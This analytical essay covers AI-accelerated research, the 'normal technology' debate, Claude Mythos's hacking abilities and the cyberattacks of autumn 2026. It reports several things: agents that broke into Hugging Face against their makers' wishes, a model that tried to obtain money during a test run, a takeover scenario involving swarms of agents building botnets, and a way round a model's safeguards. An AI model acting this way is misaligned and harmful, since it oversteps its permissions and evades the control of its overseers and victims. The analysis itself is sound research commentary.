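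On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy applies in either case, but its announcement is a forecast, so METR's estimate is better evidence that AI has already sped up research.

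Computers helped chip designers keep a steady pace as the work got harder. If METR is right, AI is now speeding up the pace itself, which is a new capability. Whether this will lead to a runaway process, often called recursive self-improvement, is a separate question. Davidson, who has used research effort and computing power to estimate when AGI would arrive, separates the two in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident than before that runaway progress will follow.

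Davidson describes a loop in which better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better models. The loop speeds up only if each round produces a bigger gain than the last. If a 10% improvement led to another of 8%, then one of 6.4%, and so on, the gains would add up to 50% and progress from the loop would die away. If the second improvement were 12% instead, and the third 14.4%, the gains would keep growing. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. They do not rule out a shortage later, when AI is doing far more of the research.

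None of this is evidence of a new harm. Faster research would be dangerous if it produced dangerous models before people learned to control them, but METR measured only the pace of research.

### The case for a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that AI's speed matters less than it seems. Its authors, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. Those effects could still be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it is a mistake to see it as a separate species.

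They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. People and businesses then decide to use those products, which spread as organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not speed up the other stages equally. For example, a model that designs a drug in a day does not shorten the years of trials that show whether the drug is safe.

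Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and harms arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Companies, courts and regulators therefore have many chances to prevent harm, and in their view would still have them if AI learned to improve itself. For this reason they favoured resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over drastic restrictions on AI. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, their argument implies that laws meant to prevent a catastrophe from AGI would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets.

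The history of electricity supports Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs and economic growth, but the incidents of July 2026 are a counterexample to their claim about risk. Hugging Face had not adopted the models that broke into it, and one of them was a model that OpenAI had never meant to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running a model in a test is a kind of deployment, but in that case deployment starts before regulators or customers know the model exists. AI research is another awkward case for them, because an AI company can start using its own new model at once, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

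In November 2026 they and a third researcher revised their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and also with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They think regulators should, for example, ask how to make drug trials faster as well as point out that trials are slow.

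The word "transformative" is less of a change than it looks, because the 2025 essay had already used it to describe electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of self-improvement has changed more. In 2025 they rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for a world beyond the one they described. Now they and Bommasani take the possibility seriously enough to test for it regularly, to get early warning. They also call for "dramatic institutional change", whereas the 2025 essay said people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. These positions are compatible if the drastic interventions are limits on building AI and the institutional change is preparation for it, but the newer position is clearly more urgent.

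Their main remaining argument against a takeoff is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's failed test designs also support this argument. This is good evidence about the models of 2026. Both sides can watch for agents that regularly produce research worth publishing, which would remove much of the argument.

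Their case is strongest for harms that depend on organisations adopting AI, such as unemployment. It offers much less reassurance about an AI system that attacks an organisation which never chose to use it.

### Mistakes that might be permanent

People who fear that AI will cause extinction fear a mistake that nobody could correct. The nearest precedent is the release of a living thing that multiplies. In 1935 Australian researchers released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across northern Australia, where there are now perhaps 200 million of them. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned in 1936 that the toads might become as great a pest as the rabbit or the prickly pear, because they had no enemies, ate almost anything and bred all year round.

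Froggatt was right about the toads, but one of his comparisons shows that such a mistake is not always permanent. Prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, had overrun more than 20 million hectares of Australia by the 1920s. Scientists then released a South American moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus, and within about ten years the caterpillars had cleared most of the land.

People who say that AI mistakes are irreversible may mean that nobody can recall a model once its files are public. That is true, but it is also true of any published secret. The harm after release depends on what people do with the copies. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, and partly for that reason, they want society to become more resilient.

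A more frightening possibility is that an AI system could keep running and copying itself against its makers' wishes, much as the toads kept multiplying. The evidence from 2026 gives this little support. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had helped to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of trouble, and says that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. A toad needs only insects and water, but an AI system that had to rent its own computers would need money. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money during its run and failed each time.

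The ability to switch a system off helps little if nobody knows that it has done anything wrong. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April, but the company did not find it until late July. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Switching a model off may also become harmful once many people depend on it. Similarly, a government could legally shut down its country's electricity supply, but hospitals and water pumps would fail.

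Irreversibility therefore differs from the other three claims. A self-sustaining AI system that people could not stop would cause a new kind of harm, but there is hardly any evidence that a current model could become one. Researchers can look for the necessary abilities without waiting for an accident, for example by testing whether a model can earn money and run copies of itself in a sealed environment. OpenAI and Anthropic did not seal their environments well enough, so these tests will need better isolation.

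## Was Claude Mythos a jump in hacking ability or the next step of a trend?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it was too good at hacking to release to the public. Seven years earlier OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and little happened after the release. Sceptics often bring up GPT-2 when a company withholds a model.

### GPT-2 in 2019

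In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English by predicting one word after another. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "concerns about the larger models being misused" and wanted time to learn from the smaller ones. OpenAI released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

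By then, withholding GPT-2 achieved little. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that several researchers had fully or partly reproduced the model, and that one of them planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. Others had already released larger models.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. Readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so OpenAI had little reason to keep withholding it. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of the gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the field needed practice in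 handling risky research.

The fear about GPT-2 was premature but not absurd. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert propaganda campaigns that used its later models. GPT-2 is also only one case, and in 2019 OpenAI had a model that people might one day misuse, whereas in 2026 Anthropic had working attacks, some of which outsiders could check.

### What Anthropic reported and what it held back

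A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a program that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed, such as taking over the computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws it found was 27 years old.

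Anthropic's clearest comparison used a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and attributed the improvement to better coding, reasoning and autonomy.

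Anthropic withheld most of its evidence as well as the model. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped criminals. For some flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code calculated from a document, so that it could later prove it had the document in April. Carlini and colleagues admitted that a hash proves nothing about what the document contains. They hired security contractors to check 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model.

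According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before criminals had a similar model, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected rivals to need six to 18 months to build a similar model.

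### Measuring months ahead of the trend

Opus 4.6 was only two months old, but AI models had been getting better at hacking for years, so some improvement was to be expected. To find out whether a model is a jump, we can use AI Impacts' method for older technologies and ask how much longer the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same result. For an ability that doubles at a steady rate, the sum in months is:

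months ahead = number of doublings × doubling time − months since the last record

Suppose the best model can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert one hour, and four months later a new model can complete four-hour tasks. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, going from one hour to four takes two doublings, or 16 months, so the new model is 12 months ahead of the trend.

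The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a revised estimate from February 2026 of 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019, but 5.7 months counting from 2024. The same imaginary model can therefore be five months ahead or nearly sixteen:

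| Estimate of the earlier trend | Doubling time | Time needed for two doublings | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, from 2019 | 9.8 months | 19.6 months | 15.6 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months | 12 |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | 5.7 months | 11.4 months | 7.4 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 5.4 |

The recent trends are the fairer standard for Mythos, because progress had already sped up and a careful forecaster would have known it. But the trend has to include only models released before Mythos, or any jump will become part of the trend it is compared with.

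AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, both beat its 8-month and 4.7-month trends. It could not measure precisely by how much, because its longest task took an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours every time. AISI also thought it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

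As with the atomic bomb, the size of the jump depends on the measure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22, an improvement of about 38%. But Mythos Preview also finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before.

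Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in finished attacks. If an attack has 20 steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, it will finish the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 36% of the time. Finished attacks are a better measure of danger than per-step success, since a hacker gains little from half an exploit, but they are a poor measure of whether progress has sped up.

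The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, wrote that Mythos was not a break in the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. Yet he called the renewed ability to build larger models "effectively a trend break". The model's size may well explain the jump in ability, but the jump is just as large with that explanation as without it.

### Epoch AI's review

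Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) is the most careful attempt to answer the question from public evidence. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

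*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester's review on the forum LessWrong, also explains why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version completed AISI's simulated attack in three of ten attempts, the same as GPT-5.5, while the later version completed it in six. Several older tests were also too easy to show a difference between the best models. On the harder ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control through 16 to 18 of 41 browser flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so through one or two.

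Seven months is a real jump, but a small one by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. The estimate has weaknesses. Epoch AI took several scores from AI companies' own reports, and one of the four tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead was Anthropic's own. But AISI's results also suggest a jump, and even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is above the trend.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they reported 262% more. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

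Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April and credited Mythos Preview with 271 of them. But in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could. It concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

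The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws fits what Anthropic later emphasized. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called building exploits the "step-change" and one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

### Aisle's small models

Aisle, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, challenged Anthropic's account within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had described and showed it to small, cheap models with some explanation. All eight models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, even though the question hinted at its location.

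Fort concluded that much of the advantage comes from the system around a model, because that system chooses the code to examine and checks the answers. He said his experiment did not show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own.

A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on the faulty code and three times on the repaired code. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so such a report is only weak evidence that the code is faulty. One model was right every time, which supports Fort's point that size isn't all that matters. Three others reported a flaw every time, so their reports were worthless as evidence.

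Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the step Fort left out. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each of two flaws, with no hints. None of the 80 attempts fully described either flaw, and only three named the right part of the file as their main finding. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function.

This is a strong objection to using Fort's experiment as proof that small models match Mythos, but it doesn't prove that older models couldn't have found the flaws. Semgrep gave each model eight attempts per flaw, while Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times across different files in OpenBSD, for just under $20,000. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have a 4% chance of finding the flaw in eight attempts and a 99% chance in a thousand.

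Aisle later produced better evidence. Fort says that after curl's developers had fixed what Mythos Preview found, Aisle's full system discovered six more confirmed flaws. If so, Mythos Preview's list was not short simply because curl had no more flaws to find. This supports his claim that a good system built on widely available models can compete at finding flaws, but it doesn't show whether such a system can compete at exploiting them.

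The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked. He wrote that Aisle had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models, a stronger claim than Fort made. The LessWrong review adds that Schneier apparently advises Aisle. But Schneier also accepted that the new models were better at attacking. He thought defenders had an advantage for now, because finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier than finding and exploiting it, but he expected that advantage to shrink. He had no doubt that the great change would come, whether with Mythos or six months earlier or later.

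### From restricted preview to general release

Anthropic's expected lead of six to 18 months did not last. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 came close to the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated attack. On 9 June Anthropic itself publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It placed tighter restrictions on the use of Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI found only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

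The US government soon ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both new models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for everybody. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, report that Anthropic believed the government acted because of a way to bypass the safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them too. Aisle had argued this way in April. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

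Riegler and colleagues argue that hacking ability comes from the whole system of model, instructions and tools, so restricting one model is not enough. This is a fair criticism of the order, since nobody had measured how much the trick added to what people could already do. The argument is less persuasive for building exploits, where Mythos Preview did far better than competing models on the same tests.

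Models whose files anyone can download were also catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of them were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Later that month, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose makers had promised to publish its files. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It averaged 17 steps, about as many as Opus 4.6. By that measure it was several months behind Mythos Preview, but it had still finished an attack that no model could finish before April.

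### Ability and danger

Mythos Preview was a moderate jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but perhaps not in the ability to find them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had raised the alarm in April, later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question. People can reasonably disagree if some mean finding flaws and others mean exploiting them.

A jump in ability does not necessarily bring an equal jump in danger. AISI's simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. As long as only selected organisations could use the model, criminals gained little from it directly. They might have gained more from GPT-5.5, which was a smaller jump but was sold to the public.

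Steady progress can also increase danger without any jump, if it carries models past an important threshold. When a company publishes a repair, hackers can study it to find the original flaw, then attack customers who haven't installed the repair. That used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of known flaws in the Linux operating system. The model chose 40 that looked usable and built working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder ones took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such a model increases the danger to customers who wait a month to install repairs, whether it followed the trend or came seven months ahead of it. The attacks since September are better evidence of how much the danger has grown.

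### Was it wise to withhold the model?

Withholding Mythos Preview could have been wise even if the model had been exactly on trend, because some model had to be the first to build exploits so reliably, and defenders could use the time before others followed. Withholding a model far above the trend could also have been pointless if a rival had released an equally capable one the next day.

The decision made many companies wait for a model they might have used to protect themselves. That harm was modest, since models already on sale could find plenty of flaws, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out. Releasing the model too early could have done more harm. Anthropic could have switched it off afterwards, as it did with its new models in June, but it could not have undone any attacks made in the meantime. The publicity that Schneier complained of is weak evidence against the decision, because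 a company would have announced it whether it was honestly worried or wanted attention.

I think Anthropic was right to give defenders a head start, but it overestimated how long that would last. When it announced the project, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and a rival with similar abilities was only weeks away.

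## Do the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 bear out the warnings?

In the autumn of 2026, officials in several countries reported a sharp rise in cyberattacks by people using AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. The attacks were mostly familiar crimes at a faster pace. They are a poor test of his warning because it was about agents acting against their makers' wishes, not about criminals.

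### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) started from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but he argued that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet in six to twelve months' time by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

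Amodei predicted that a swarm would be able to take over the internet, but he did not say that it would. His forecast concerns only agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's were, so it does not apply if companies make their agents behave better. The essay mentions "necessary guardrails" only to say that without them the damage would keep growing after a takeover.

Berkowitz (2026) reported the essay on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, so the period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027. The absence of a takeover by December does not count against his forecast, because even someone who fully believed it would not have expected one yet.

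Security experts quoted in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, disagreed about whether the forecast was plausible. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, partly answered this objection by saying that agents would need to break into only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. He also said that swarms of agents could already do billions of dollars in damage.

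Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power, whereas earlier botnets ran on hijacked machines that cost their controllers almost nothing. A company that sells access to a model can cut the agents off, and attackers who use a free model still have to pay for the computers. This limit matters less if the agents can steal computing power, and a botnet that hijacked data centres would have plenty of it.

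Very large botnets have existed before. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, although Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw it first used. Its makers did surprisingly little with it. A swarm of agents would be different if it could break into many kinds of system and find another way in whenever someone patched a flaw.

### Three explanations and what they predict

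The autumn's events have at least three possible interpretations. AI may have let attackers overcome limits that used to hold them back, which would be a real break from the past. It may have sped up familiar crime. Or the threat may have been exaggerated, so that alarm grew much more than the danger did.

| | A real break | Faster familiar crime | An inflated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | Rises sharply | Rises sharply | Changes little, once people allow for better reporting |
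| Methods | New, or able to defeat ordinary defences | Known, but quicker and cheaper | Known |
| Attackers | Small groups do what only states could do, or agents attack on their own | The usual criminals and states do more | The usual criminals and states do about as much as before |
| Newly published flaws | Hackers break into neglected servers in large numbers within days | Skilled hackers use some flaws quickly, and others follow | Few hackers succeed, and the response does more harm than they do |

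A rising number of attacks is evidence that the threat was not exaggerated, but it cannot show whether existing crime has sped up or something new has begun. The attackers' methods, and whether ordinary defences still work against them, are better evidence on that question.

### PHP2Shell

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, published fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use the flaws to run commands on someone else's server without a password.

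Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, says that PHP powers about 70% of websites and web servers. Nobody knows how many sites were at risk, though the 70% figure is often mistaken for that number. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), researchers had demonstrated a complete attack on servers running PHP inside Apache with default settings. On another common setup, the attack depended on the website's own code. Whittaker thought millions of sites and servers were still unpatched at the end of October.

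Both flaws arose from the way PHP handled errors. PHP limits the memory that each request to a website may use. With one flaw, if a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave data half-finished and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory in a way an attacker could exploit. The other flaw let one request use memory that had belonged to an earlier one.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could show how a hacker would use it. Every possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same flaw. On 24 August, researchers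 at the security firm Wiz reported another way to attack.

Calif's team had used AI, which helped mainly by turning a known weakness into a working attack. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The coincidence in August was also a warning that if two teams could reach the same result on the same day, a third with worse intentions might soon do so too.

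Someone may have been close to exploiting the flaws before they were disclosed. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Amazon saw an attempt to use them on about 17 October. Whittaker suggests that skilled hackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. On 20 October the flaws' official identification numbers leaked online, and the PHP Foundation had to disclose the flaws sooner than planned.

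*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline in response. Some banks in Japan did the same. But the attackers had little success at first. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

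Some attacks did work later. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed on 26 October that hackers were using the flaws. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers with links to China attacked targets in four countries and broke into 24 firewalls, one of which gave them access to a network connected to the US government. The breach is serious, but the campaign looks like ordinary espionage by a capable state. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, found that the mass attacks people had feared had not happened by 27 October.

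One main reason was that the coalition that prepared the repairs had given them to the largest web hosts in advance, and the secret largely held until the last two days. The other was that the flaws were very hard to exploit. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote that none of the attack programs posted online seemed to work. Calif and another security firm had working ones but kept them private.

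### Emergency or overreaction?

Security professionals were still arguing about the episode in December, when the trade publication TechTarget asked whether it had been a real emergency or mass hysteria (*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026)).

Troy Hunt, who runs a well-known service that tells people when their passwords have leaked, gave the best argument that the danger was smaller than it looked. In *Weekly Update 527*, Hunt (2026) rejected the idea that repairs had prevented a disaster. He argued that the owners of a "massive trove" of websites never repair anything, and that hackers would have taken over those sites if the flaws had been easy to use. The hackers had not done so. Quiggin reasoned the same way about Italy and the millennium bug, but Hunt's case is stronger because many of the abandoned sites had presumably received no repairs at all, unlike Italy's computers.

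The security company GreyNoise has more direct evidence, because it runs deliberately vulnerable servers to observe attacks. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws between 21 and 28 October. Two succeeded, or about one in 105,000, both by the same attacker. Repairs can't explain the low success rate, since the servers that the attacker broke into had none. If easily exploited flaws had a 5% chance of producing so few successes, and hard-to-exploit flaws a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 18 in favour of the flaws being hard to exploit.

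Flaws that are hard to exploit can still justify an emergency response. On 21 October, defenders knew that Calif had a working attack and that AI models could sometimes build an exploit from a published repair in less than a day. They did not know how long criminals would need. The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, called the flaws harder to exploit than expected, so even specialists had feared worse. Sanabria thought defenders had been lucky "SO FAR" and hoped the hype had helped them get support for urgent repairs. GreyNoise's dates partly support him, because at least one attacker needed only a week. Both successful attacks took place on 28 October, the day after Hunt published.

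What happened to unrepaired servers over the following months could settle much of this. Researchers could take a random sample of servers that still lacked the repair at the end of the year and count how many had been hacked through these flaws. They would have to trace each break-in to its cause, because people who neglect one repair tend to neglect others, and their servers get hacked more often anyway. They would also need to know when criminals first had a reliable exploit. The hurry was justified if criminals began breaking into large numbers of servers a few weeks after the announcement. If criminals had a reliable exploit by November and still left most neglected servers alone, most owners could safely have waited for their usual maintenance.

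A system described as "repaired" may also still be vulnerable. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* on 19 November that PHP's maintainers had fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that their October repair had not completely closed. Some owners who thought they had dealt with PHP2Shell were therefore still partly exposed.

The dispute would also be easier to settle if people said which response they meant, because giving large hosts the fixes in secret could have been wise even if taking a bank offline was excessive. Sharing the fixes protected many sites and disrupted few people. Taking a bank offline inconveniences its customers at once, so it needs stronger evidence that an attack is likely within hours.

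### The Binance theft

In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. The theft was more than four times the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

The Binance theft was extraordinarily large, but most of the method was old. According to a Futurism report on Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. North Korean hackers have used fake job offers for years to install malware on people's computers. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the AI tool was new, and that it belonged to Binance. The hackers could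 have done everything else without AI.

If he is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI has made hackers more capable. It is better evidence that when a company gives an AI tool access to its systems, it also gives that access to anyone who can take control of the tool. The size of the theft is also a poor measure of the hackers' skill, because it depends on how much money the victim kept in one place.

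### The official figures

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. People think many of the breaches involved AI.

The announcement of PHP2Shell cannot have inflated this count by frightening companies into reporting more, because it came five days after the count ended. Other things could have inflated it. If hackers break into one supplier, each of its customers may have to file a report, so a single attack can produce dozens. Companies may also have looked harder for break-ins after the summer's news about AI agents. It would take a great many such reports to explain an eightfold rise, but attacks could have increased much less than reports did.

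On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

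This is the best single piece of evidence about the autumn, because it covers methods as well as numbers. However, the centre can describe only attacks that somebody noticed, and a really new method might be harder to notice. "Not novel" is also less comforting for the many organisations without good security practice. A hospital that survived with poor defences because few criminals had time to attack it is in more danger when attacks take less time, even if every method is twenty years old.

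On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). This deserves attention because the old warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" were also about attacks on infrastructure. But hackers have targeted power and water companies for many years, and a company can be targeted without being shut down. A long power cut that investigators traced to one of these campaigns would be much stronger evidence of a break with the past.

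### The outages of 12 to 17 November

For six days in mid-November, one large organisation after another lost the use of its computers. The outages seem to have come mainly from hurried attempts to repair flaws that AI had found, though many people suspected that AI was attacking the organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), an interview with the cybersecurity specialist Adam Segal, reports that government officials ruled out both hostile states and criminal gangs.

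The explanations were not equally specific:

| Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook failed for a day | Apparently the repair of a flaw |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States stopped until 14 November | Apparently a software update |
| United, Delta, JPMorgan Chase, Marriott and Apple | Customers lost services | Only the officials' general explanation of hurried repairs |
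| National Security Agency | A classified internal network failed | Only the officials' general explanation |

Adam Segal said only that Microsoft's and the aviation agency's failures "seem" to fit this explanation. He also thought hackers really had broken into some government bodies around the same time, including the FBI and the CIA, apparently to steal information rather than cause disruption. Both kinds of event were in the news that month, which made them easy to confuse.

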